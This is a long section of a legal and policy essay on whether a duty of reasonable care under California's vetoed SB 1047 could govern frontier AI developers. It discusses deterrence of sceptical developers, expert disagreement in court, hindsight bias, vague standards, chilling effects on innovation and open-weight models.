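Anthropic would have been subject to the bill, so it had an interest in being free to write its own protocol. Its position was also in some tension with its own warnings. It told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and it had told the Assembly that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage such risks. If so, it seems risky to let the state act against a weak protocol only after a catastrophe. Anthropic's answer was that officials would probably choose the wrong measures, which could waste effort and discredit later regulation. That is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to limit injunctions against a developer that has done almost no testing, because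 a judge could see that the company had barely tried without knowing the best method.

### What should a sceptic object to?

Anthropic also claimed that deterrence "should appeal to honest skeptics", who could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against dangers they did not believe in. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview with Weil, opens with the similar thought that a company's liability grows with the risks it takes, so nobody has anything to worry about if the systems are safe.

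The threat of damages after a catastrophe does little to deter a developer that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a developer could owe $10 billion. If it puts the annual chance of this at one in a million, it should expect to pay an average of $10,000 a year. If it puts the chance at 1%, it should expect to pay $100 million a year. The test of care is objective, so a court would not accept the first developer's sincere disbelief as an excuse, but a developer that expects no catastrophe has little reason to fear that test.

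But care costs money even if no lawsuit follows. Under SB 1047, a sceptical developer would have had to pay for a protocol, tests, an annual audit and a signed assessment, even if it thought they achieved nothing. It might also have been sued before any harm happened. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible can still think an Attorney General is likely to see it as a real risk. The company's directors, investors and insurers may see it that way too, and insist on precautions that its engineers consider pointless. Sceptics outside these companies could also lose out if developers delayed or withheld models they wanted to use. The argument therefore works much better for Anthropic's July proposal than for the final bill, but it doesn't fully work for either.

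It also exposes a weakness in deterrence. Suppose a $5 million test would reduce the chance of that $10 billion loss by one in 500, which makes the test worth $20 million. A developer that believes the reduction is only one in 100,000 will value the test at $100,000 and skip it. Such a sceptic can easily accept liability because it hardly changes what they do. The court may later find the developer careless, but by then other people will have suffered the harm.

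Few of the companies that SB 1047 would have covered could claim to be sceptics. According to an essay in The Nation (2024), all the companies likely to be covered, including opponents of the bill such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, believed or said they believed that their most powerful models might soon pose such risks. They could still object that the bill was a poor way to deal with those risks.

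The legislature left open whether a given developer had taken an unreasonable risk, but it had already decided that the danger was worth acting on. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill was meant to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms". Its computing thresholds, list of critical harms and compliance costs reflect the same judgment. If the required paperwork and audits cost a developer $5 million a year, and the harm to avoid is $10 billion, they are worth it only if they cut the yearly probability of that harm by at least one in 2,000. A legislator could vote for the bill without naming a probability, but would find it hard to justify that vote while believing the risk was close to zero.

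### Did the bill only restate existing law?

Supporters often replied to sceptics that developers already owed this duty. Zvi wrote that reasonable care is the default in common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions, and that a careless developer whose model caused a critical harm would be sued under current law. Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, making the same point. Anthropic was a little more careful and described the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law".

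After the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office made a different claim, quoting him as saying that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, so making it law is a real change even if every company is keeping it at the time.

The claim that common law already requires reasonable care is useful against opponents who treated it as a new burden, but it means supporters have to explain why they needed a bill. Zvi thought the bill's main contribution was transparency, since developers would have to publish their plans and test results. After a disaster, a court would also have the protocol as evidence, and the Attorney General would clearly be entitled to sue. Ramakrishnan also told Marcus that tort law can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. That seems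 plausible for engineers and founders, although a company that can spend $100 million on training a model can also afford legal advice about negligence.

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer and an injured person could argue for years about whether the developer had any duty to prevent a criminal's misuse of its model. SB 1047 would have expressly imposed that duty for critical harms. "Restatement" therefore fairly describes the bill's duty not to cause harm carelessly, but it understates what the bill would have done about misuse, which accounts for much of the worry about weapons and cyberattacks.

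Newsom's veto left the existing duty in place and its scope uncertain. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the common law of torts will largely govern frontier development until stronger regulation arrives. He calls tort liability inadequate for the task and in some respects "actively perverse", and wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is harmed.

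## Can courts judge a risk on which experts disagree?

A duty of reasonable care spares the legislature from deciding how likely a disaster is, but the developer still has to decide this when it chooses whether to pay for a precaution. It also has to guess what a court would think of that choice. If a disaster follows, a judge or jury has to decide how likely it was, usually with less knowledge of the model.

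### Two experts and one precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and halves the chance that releasing a model leads to a $100 billion harm. Under the Hand formula, a developer is careless to omit it only if it would remove more than 0.2 percentage points of risk ($200 million ÷ $100 billion). Since the precaution removes half the risk, the risk without it must be above 0.4%.

One expert puts the risk at 0.02%. She calculates that the precaution would remove 0.01 percentage points of that risk and save an expected $10 million, so she considers it wasteful. Another expert, who puts the risk at 4%, calculates that it would remove 2 percentage points and save an expected $2 billion, so he considers it mandatory. Both have applied the formula correctly. A court can use the formula to work out whether a given probability justifies the precaution, but not to decide which expert's estimate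 to believe.

Averaging the two estimates doesn't help much. Their ordinary average is 2.01%, which makes the precaution worth about $1 billion. But the estimates differ by a factor of 200, so a statistician might prefer the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. That gives about 0.28%, which makes the precaution worth only $141 million. The developer would be careless under the first method but not under the second.

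### Foreseeability and expert evidence

A court would normally ask whether a reasonable developer could have foreseen this general kind of harm. That is probably easy to show for the disasters listed in SB 1047, because developers have publicly warned of them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, expect more difficulty when a system acts on its own. For instance, a user might ask an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system might send out other AI agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this autonomy obscures what the people involved could have foreseen, and they want courts to examine the system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. But a court would still need some idea of the danger to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The two experts in the example could agree that the catastrophe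 was foreseeable and still disagree about whether preventing it was worth $200 million.

Jurors can hear either expert's figure only if the judge admits it. In the leading federal case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, and the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable. Judges may ask whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field generally accepts it. Since December 2023, the federal rule on experts has expressly required the side offering the testimony to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

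California's courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) on expert testimony. A small maker of dental implants, with yearly profits of about $100,000, claimed that the university had mishandled a clinical study and so kept it from becoming an industry leader. Its expert estimated the lost profits at anywhere from about $200 million to more than $1 billion, depending on how innovative the jurors thought the company was. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony as too speculative. It also cautioned judges not to resolve scientific controversies themselves or exclude an expert merely because they find the other side more persuasive.

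An estimate that a model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe could easily fail under either case. Nobody can check it against a record of similar catastrophes, so it has no known error rate, and researchers have no generally accepted way of producing such a figure. The 0.02% estimate has the same faults. A narrower claim, such as an expert's report that she got past a safeguard in 30 of 1,000 attempts, would do better because she can explain her method and the other side can repeat it. The rules of evidence would therefore tend to push a trial towards measured results. That is much more useful in a dispute about a cheap safeguard that plainly failed than in one about whether the developer should have delayed a release by six months.

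Judges can also appoint neutral experts, though they seldom do. In the 1990s the federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases in question. Those scientists could review studies of many patients, but a neutral panel on AI catastrophe would have no comparable studies, and its members might divide as the parties' experts had.

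### How does the burden of proof produce a verdict?

A court that can't tell which expert is right still has to decide the case. The plaintiff must show that the developer was more likely than not careless. If the judge excludes both figures, or the jurors find both experts equally convincing, the plaintiff loses unless other evidence shows carelessness. That verdict would not establish that the risk was 0.02%, and another injured person could later sue the same developer, call the same witnesses and win.

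The burden of proof does not settle what jurors should do when they are unsure which estimate is right. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that the low estimate is right and a 40% chance that the high one is. They could find for the developer, reasoning that the plaintiff had to prove a risk above 0.4% and that the risk was probably lower.

But suppose the developer had held exactly the same beliefs before release. It would have expected the precaution to save

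(0.6 × $10 million) + (0.4 × $2 billion) = $806 million,

which is four times the cost. A careful company would have taken it. The jurors could therefore reason that the plaintiff only had to prove that a reasonable person, knowing about the disagreement, would have taken the precaution. In this example, that would be true even if the high estimate had only a 10% chance of being right.

This second approach seems closer to the idea of reasonable care, because the developer had to act without knowing which expert was right. But it is vulnerable to extreme claims. If a witness put the risk at 50%, the precaution would be worth $250 million even to jurors who gave him only a 1% chance of being right. The judge's power to exclude unreliable experts would then matter a great deal. Ordinary jury instructions don't explain which approach to take, so a lot would depend on how the lawyers put the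 question.

The Attorney General would ordinarily have had to meet the same burden when asking a court to stop a release under SB 1047. If the evidence had been evenly balanced, the release would have gone ahead.

### Judging after the event

Jurors also have to judge the developer by what it could have known before the accident, and experiments suggest that people find this difficult. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to employ an operator in winter, when ice or loose boats could jam under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the participants learned that employing the operator was justified if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

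Some participants played members of a planning committee that had to decide, before any flood, whether to hire the operator. Others played jurors who heard nearly the same evidence after a flood had damaged a bakery. Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24%) wanted to hire the operator, but 15 of the 26 jurors (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned another group of jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. These instructions made almost no difference, and 14 of those 25 jurors (56%) still found the city liable.

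The participants decided without discussing the case, and the researchers did not tell the jurors about the burden of proof. Jurors who knew about it might have found the city liable less often. The experiment also doesn't show that the committee members were right, since Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. The probabilities need caution too, because participants who favoured the precaution put the chance of a flood at 16% to 18% on average, and those who didn't put it at about 7%, whether or not they knew about the flood. Some may have chosen a side first and then a number to fit, and jurors in an AI case might do the same.

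Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for this and four other common errors of judgment. The judges read about a case on appeal, learned how the appeals court had ruled, and said which ruling had been most likely beforehand. Different judges were given different rulings, which had a significant effect on their answers. However, the judges were predicting an appeal, not deciding whether anyone had been careless.

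Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan asked 84 German judges to assess negligence in a criminal case, which they read either with or without its outcome. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, a summary of their 2016 study, reports that the judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether harm in general was foreseeable, though they may have understood that question differently.

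A related problem could arise if a developer adds a missing safeguard after an accident. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use such a repair to prove carelessness, because that would discourage repairs. But a judge who has heard about the repair may find it hard to ignore. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes an experiment in which Ohio judges considered a man's claim that a badly designed petrol container had exploded and burned him. None of the judges who read only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable, compared with 25% of those who also read about a later recall letter that another judge had excluded from evidence.

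These experiments don't show how often hindsight changes real verdicts. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed the research on judges in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* and found no usable estimate of how many cases such errors affect. They also think the research probably makes judges look worse than they are, because it focuses on their failings.

An AI catastrophe may be an especially hard case for a jury. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, gave a series of accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They made particularly large errors in applying negligence rules when the probability of an accident was low and the loss was great. State judges were less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk and less likely to expect zero risk. That is some reason to prefer a judge, but the broader case against juries is disputed. Viscusi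 and Reid Hastie argued elsewhere that juries are likely to set punitive damages badly, largely because of hindsight bias. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, replied that their evidence did not justify change.

### Should a developer write down its estimate?

Calculating the costs and benefits of a precaution before release could weaken a developer's position in court. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car-accident case. In some versions, the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the risk and decided against the improvement. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done this analysis. They also awarded larger sums when the company had placed a higher value on safety, because they used its figure as a starting point.

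Something similar may have happened in a real case in 1999, when a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun did not find the experimental result surprising, and pointed to the public anger at Ford for deciding against an $11 safety change to each Pinto on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis.

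Suppose an AI developer puts the chance of the $100 billion harm at 0.3%. The $200 million precaution would lower that chance by 0.15 percentage points and so reduce the expected harm by $150 million. The developer records this calculation and decides not to take the precaution. Under the Hand formula, the developer acted with reasonable care if its estimate was reasonable. But after a catastrophe, jurors would read that the company had expected a 3 in 1,000 chance of disaster and had rejected the precaution to save money.

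Developers therefore have another reason not to investigate a risk and, if they do investigate it, a reason to call it "low" rather than give a number. SB 1047's annual assessment would have allowed them to leave out the number.

The manufacturer in the car experiment had turned down a safety improvement, so the result doesn't show that jurors would punish every company that writes down a risk. A developer that paid for the precautions its analysis supported would be in a much better position. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, also found that the size of awards varied with how the analysis was presented at trial. A developer might do better with a document that explains how it tried to protect people than with one that only weighs deaths against dollar costs.

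### Can a court correct for hindsight?

One proposal is to split, or bifurcate, the trial so that jurors decide whether the developer took reasonable care before they hear about the accident. American courts often try liability and damages separately, but in 1995 Kamin and Rachlinski called a split meant to hide the outcome unprecedented. Jurors would probably guess from the lawsuit itself that something had gone wrong, and they would already know about a catastrophe that had killed thousands of people. A court could also ask experts to assess the developer's decisions without telling them the outcome, but Palo Alto University notes that this would be impossible in a highly publicised case.

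A court could instead try to give jurors a reliable probability. Kneer and Skoczen's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one scenario, a farmer spends her budget on her workers' kitchens rather than flood barriers. Some participants read that the river stayed low, while others read that a flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths judged her more negligent. When an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%, the difference in negligence ratings fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

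Showing participants both possible endings before telling them which one had happened reduced the difference even more. The instruction in the bridge experiment may have failed because jurors were only asked to imagine other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that a verdict form could require jurors to write some down.

The expert's 5% figure was undisputed, however. In the AI example, jurors would hear 0.02% from one side and 4% from the other, and the catastrophe could influence which they believed. Kneer and Skoczen also warn that expert estimates have such a strong effect that courts should be very careful about whom they allow to give them. They think the older *Frye* test, which requires general acceptance among scientists, may be more reliable than *Daubert*. A judge who applied *Frye* in an AI case might well exclude both estimates.

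Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not remove every effect of the outcome on jurors. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless. Kneer found in experiments that people's ordinary idea of reasonableness depends partly on how things turn out. If so, some jurors may consider the outcome relevant even after the judge tells them to ignore it.

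Courts can rely more safely on what the developer did and recorded at the time. An accident doesn't change whether the company ran the tests it promised or when a manager read the results. SB 1047's four considerations favoured such evidence, which is most useful against a developer that broke its own protocol. If the developer did everything it promised, the court has to decide whether it promised enough, and that depends on how dangerous the model seemed. A week of testing might be reasonable if the risk is 0.02% and far too little if it is 4%.

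Developers may also take more care if they expect courts to be biased by hindsight. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study this problem for financial auditors. In the model, auditors would probably take excessive care, and neither capping damages nor requiring gross negligence would generally solve the problem. Some extra care could be useful from an AI developer that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe, but there is no reason to expect the courts' bias to cancel out the developer's error.

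### What does one accident, or none, show?

A juror can rationally change their estimate of a risk after an accident. Suppose a juror starts with no view about which of the two experts is right, and then learns that the first release caused a catastrophe. A catastrophe was 200 times as likely if the risk was 4% as if it was 0.02%. If those are the only two possibilities, the juror should now be more than 99% sure that the high estimate was correct. Even a juror who had given the high estimate a 1% chance of being correct should now give it about 67%.

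But the juror has learned about the actual risk, not about what a careful developer would have believed before release. A developer could have had good reasons to accept the low estimate and still have been wrong.

The absence of an accident shows much less, so a developer's clean record is fairly weak evidence in defense of a release. If each release carried a 4% risk, ten releases would still have a 66% chance of passing without a catastrophe. After ten releases without one, a juror who started undecided should still think there is a 40% chance that the high estimate is right. It would take about 750 releases without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below the 0.4% at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. Even that assumes every release carries the same risk, which is unlikely when developers keep making their models more capable.

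A court can learn more from smaller failures, because they happen more often. If testers get past a safeguard in 30 of 1,000 attempts, the court has a measured failure rate for one step towards a catastrophe. It would still have to estimate how many people would try to use the model for an attack, and how many of them could carry it out.

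## Is reasonable care too vague, and does it chill development?

A developer that can't tell whether a court will believe the 0.02% expert or the 4% expert can't be sure how much care to take. Opponents of SB 1047 emphasized this uncertainty in 2024, but they often combined three complaints. They said that developers could not know in advance what the law required, that officials and juries might stretch the standard, and that fear of liability would slow or stop useful work. They worried most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It helps to consider the complaints separately, because a vague law doesn't necessarily deter anyone and even a clear law can drive a useful product off the market.

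### What did the critics object to?

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, told Senator Wiener on 2 August that his bill was "troublingly vague". One of its main examples was "reasonable assurance", which the draft explained only by ruling out full or practical certainty. The firm accepted that lawsuits could give the bill's terms meaning over time, but it expected a "chilling effect in the short-term", when it thought AI development would matter most.

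Wiener replaced "assurance" with "care" thirteen days later. This partly answered the complaint, because courts have been deciding what reasonable care means for well over a century. But they had not decided how much testing a frontier model needs, so a lawyer could have explained the legal standard to a developer without being able to say whether two months of testing would meet it.

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, also criticized an earlier draft, complaining of a "huge gray zone". In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he asked how a team could describe the harms its model might cause when even leading researchers were unsure. He also feared that "some aggressive prosecutor" might persuade a jury years later that a developer's safeguards were unreasonable, even if the developer had sincerely thought them reasonable. After the Assembly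 passed the amended bill, he again called it ambiguous in Time, but accepted that some of the changes had made it "less bad".

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a *Fortune* commentary that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that liability for misuse would make developers "pull back and act defensively" (Li, 2024).

OpenAI (2024) wrote after the August amendments that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation", and asked for federal policies offering "clarity and certainty". Its letter did not mention reasonable care or liability. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, because OpenAI had objected to state agencies overseeing protocols on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But that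 objection concerned which government should regulate, and a federal duty of reasonable care would have been just as vague.

### Does a vague standard lead to too much care?

In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee (1986) found that uncertainty about a legal standard can make a company either too cautious or too careless. Critics of vague laws usually assume that the uncertainty makes companies too cautious.

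Suppose a developer can take low, middle or high care, with the costs shown below in millions of dollars. Middle care is best for society because it has the lowest combined cost of precautions and expected harm. If everyone knew that a court would require exactly middle care, the developer would take it. Low care would expose it to the full $40 million of expected harm, and high care would cost $10 million more than necessary. But suppose the developer knows only the chance that a court will hold it liable if harm occurs.

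| | Low care | Middle care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Expected harm to others | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Total cost to society | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Chance of liability after harm, severe courts | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| Developer's expected cost, severe courts | 36 | 22 | 20.75 |
| Chance of liability after harm, lenient courts | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Developer's expected cost, lenient courts | 8 | 12 | 20 |

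If courts are severe, the developer chooses high care. Moving up from middle care costs it $10 million and prevents only $5 million of harm, which is a waste for society, but it also cuts the chance of liability from 60% to 5%, so the developer's expected payments fall by $11.25 million. If courts are lenient, the developer chooses low care. Moving up to middle care would cost it $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm, but would reduce its expected payments by only $6 million.

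An earlier version of the analysis, by Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, gives the general condition. Let x be the amount of risk a company imposes on others, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that a court will find that amount of risk unreasonable. At the best level of risk, x*, the company has a reason to be more careful than it should be if

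F′(x*) × L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*),

where the prime marks show how fast each quantity rises with risk. The left side is what the company gains because a little more care improves its chance of paying nothing at all. The right side is the part of the prevented harm that the company would probably not have had to pay for anyway. If the right side is larger, the company takes too little care.

This condition suggests that mild vagueness makes developers too careful and severe vagueness makes them too careless. For example, suppose harm rises in proportion to risk, a developer thinks a court is equally likely to set its limit above or below the best level, and the possible limits form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The developer will then lean towards too much care if the limit has at least a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of about 2.2 of the best level, and towards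 too little if the limits are more spread out. The two experts in the previous section differed by a factor of 200. If courts' decisions varied anything like that much, we should worry that developers would take too little care.

The 1985 paper shows that companies that dislike risk will take more care than its basic model predicts. But it also shows that a company has no incentive to be too careful if a court makes it pay only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. The "but for" test in negligence law sometimes limits damages in this way. For example, a developer that skipped an extra month of testing should owe nothing for an attack that would have succeeded even after that month.

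Uncertainty can hurt a company even when it hardly changes the company's behaviour. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* argues that a company already taking the level of care that suits it best loses little by adjusting that level slightly, but loses much more from a higher chance that a regulator will disapprove. This helps explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. Their 2017 summary of the paper, published under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, connects the harm to targeted enforcement, in which bigger departures from the law are more likely to attract action. OpenAI's request for "clarity and certainty" is therefore good evidence that vagueness hurts developers, but rather weak evidence that it would change what they build.

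### Could officials and juries stretch the standard?

The experiments on hindsight give some support to Ng's fear of an unpredictable jury, because they found that people judge the same precautions more harshly when they know about an accident. His fear of prison is much less well supported, since the August amendments removed the threat of perjury charges.

Andreessen Horowitz warned that the standard could grow through official guidelines, which courts and regulators often treat as a sign of what is reasonable even if nobody has to follow them. An open-source developer could then be sued for departing from supposedly voluntary advice. The warning fairly describes how courts use such guidance, so an unelected board could influence a developer's liability without making a binding rule.

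In his early 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who followed the debate over SB 1047, describes how a few judges and scholars expanded American product liability in the mid-twentieth century, mostly without legislative votes. They hoped that companies would compete to be safest. Ball thinks this failed, raising the cost of insurance and medicine and discouraging new products.

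Ball's main example of a jury overruling experts is the case of Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after being soaked with the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury ordered Monsanto to pay him $289 million, which appeals later reduced to $21 million. Ball says that the US Environmental Protection Agency, the European Commission and the World Health Organization all consider Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, unlikely to cause cancer. But the World Health Organization's own cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so the jury was taking one side of an expert dispute. That may make the case even more relevant to AI, because where expert bodies disagree, a company can't protect itself just by finding one that considers its product safe.

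Ball directs most of his criticism at strict liability. He suggests that reformers should perhaps turn to negligence, whose reasonable-care standard he calls "much more lenient". His history is still a warning for supporters of SB 1047, because it shows that courts can greatly expand liability over a few decades, but it doesn't show that a duty of reasonable care must expand in the same way. Ball notes that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has moved claims about defective designs back towards a negligence test.

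### Does liability slow innovation?

SafeSecureAI's *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* responds to the fear that liability would chill development. It argues that if liability changes a developer's mind about releasing a model, the developer itself must believe the risk of catastrophe is too high.

A developer may still withhold a model that is worth releasing, because it receives only part of the model's benefits and may fear that a court will make a mistake. Suppose a free model would be worth $100 million to the public and earn its developer $5 million, while its expected harm is $10 million, so releasing it would be worthwhile. If the developer sees a 60% chance that a court would wrongly call the release careless after any harm, it expects to pay $6 million in damages. That is more than it would earn, so it withholds the model even if it believes the release is safe enough.

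Evidence from other industries on how often this happens is mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending and new product introductions. Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, but very high costs were associated with less. At the average level in their sample, liability increased research spending relative to sales by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to make them safer.

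In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a similar effect in medicine. State laws that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with significantly fewer medical device patents, especially in fields where patients often sue. A likely reason is that doctors who face lawsuits will pay for devices that make treatment safer.

But their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found a substantial chilling effect. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants began suing large chemical companies that had supplied the plastic, because the small company that made the implants had gone bankrupt. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. Several suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, a business that had brought them very little revenue. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with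 patents on other medical devices before and after the lawsuits, and estimated that implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not change significantly, so the damage was to the companies that depended on them for materials. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect most suppliers of such materials.

Light aircraft are often cited as an industry that liability nearly destroyed. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits for much of the decline. Fuel prices, recession and a large stock of used aircraft also reduced demand, so the fall in shipments can't measure the effect of liability. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna soon resumed making the small piston-engined planes it had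 abandoned in 1986. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became about 14% less likely once an aircraft was old enough for this protection to apply. Owners and pilots probably took more care when they could no longer expect to recover money from the manufacturer.

These results apply only partly to AI. Most manufacturers in the 1993 study faced fairly frequent claims, so they and their insurers could learn from them, whereas an AI catastrophe would be rare and could cause more damage than the developer's assets would cover. Patents and research spending also don't measure whether an invention was worth having. Still, the studies give a reason to doubt that every increase in liability reduces innovation. They suggest that the risk to innovation is greatest where a company earns little from a product but could face enormous claims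 over what others do with it.

Critics in 2024 had no comparable measurements for AI. Andreessen Horowitz and Representative Zoe Lofgren pointed out that Meta had withheld a model from Europe because of European Union rules, and Andreessen Horowitz added that Apple had withheld AI features. Both companies were reacting to regulation (in Apple's case a competition law), so the examples show that companies will avoid a jurisdiction but are little evidence of how they respond to negligence liability. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) also offers no measurements for the claim that "radically unpredictable exposure" chills innovation, citing legal scholarship from 2014 and 2019 instead.

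Such a chilling effect would be hard to measure. Only a few companies build the largest models, and ordinary negligence law already applied to them before SB 1047, so researchers have no comparison group of developers free from the duty. Researchers could ask developers which releases they had cancelled on legal advice, but companies lobbying against liability would have an incentive to exaggerate.

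### Open weights

Developers of open models resemble the implant suppliers in some important ways. They may earn nothing from a stranger's use of the model, they can't watch what the stranger does, and they may have far more money than the person who causes the harm. Lofgren predicted in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the "natural response" to liability for misuse would be to stop releasing open-source models. Smaller companies would then lose access to models they could not afford to build. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which addressed an earlier draft, acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model but called it a gradual "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

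Critics often compared models to ordinary tools. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), from the AI laboratory Answer.AI, argued that a model's creator, like the maker of a word processor, cannot prevent every harmful use. Ng made the same point about electric motors, which can be used in a blender or a guided bomb. Eight members of Congress told Newsom it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

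But reasonable care doesn't require complete control. Wiener wrote in May, in an open letter on the website SafeSecureAI (2024), that developers would not have to reduce risk to zero and that he had rejected automatic liability for damage. Gary Marcus similarly replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill concerned a few very serious harms and did not require developers to predict every use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener also pointed to changes he had made for the open-source community, including the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and amendments that limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer".

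Those changes answered Li's fear that developers would have to switch off other people's copies, but a deeper difficulty remained. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, block a suspicious account, and add a safeguard when it finds a weakness. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of these things for copies that others run, and users may be able to train the safeguards away. It therefore has to take nearly all its precautions before release, and for some models the only effective one might be to withhold the weights.

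Under the Hand formula, the burden of that precaution would include everything the public would lose by not having the model. Withholding a model that adds little to what criminals can already do would deprive the public of a lot and prevent very little harm, so a careful developer could release it. The answer might be different for a model that, in testing, helped novices make a pathogen. A duty of reasonable care would therefore restrict open release mainly for the most capable models, roughly as the coalition feared, but the restriction would depend on each model's test results. This flexibility is useful because a rule written in 2024 might have banned harmless releases or allowed dangerous ones a few years later.

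A developer would still worry that a court would undervalue small benefits to thousands of users and give too much weight to one terrible harm. The four considerations in section 22606(b) would not have eased that worry, because they did not include usefulness. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing after the August amendments, also argued that a California law would achieve little because people could release a model in another state and Californians could download it. That limits what any one state can do, but a developer that moved its offices out of California could still face a lawsuit from people its model injured there.

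### What could fill in the standard?

Lofgren complained that SB 1047 relied on guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "which does not yet exist", but NIST had published a guide to the risks of generative AI on 26 July 2024, twelve days before her letter, along with a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In the draft, NIST advised developers to estimate possible misuse before building a model, measure the risk through testing, and release the model only once they had managed that risk adequately. Lofgren was right that the science was immature, and neither document specified what score on a dangerous-capability test should stop a release.

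Even so, such guidance narrows the range of plausible answers about what counts as reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz's two complaints partly conflict, because if courts treat voluntary guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable, the standard is less vague than the firm claimed. A developer that has followed all the guidelines can't be certain of winning, but it can judge its chances in court much better than one that has to guess what is required.

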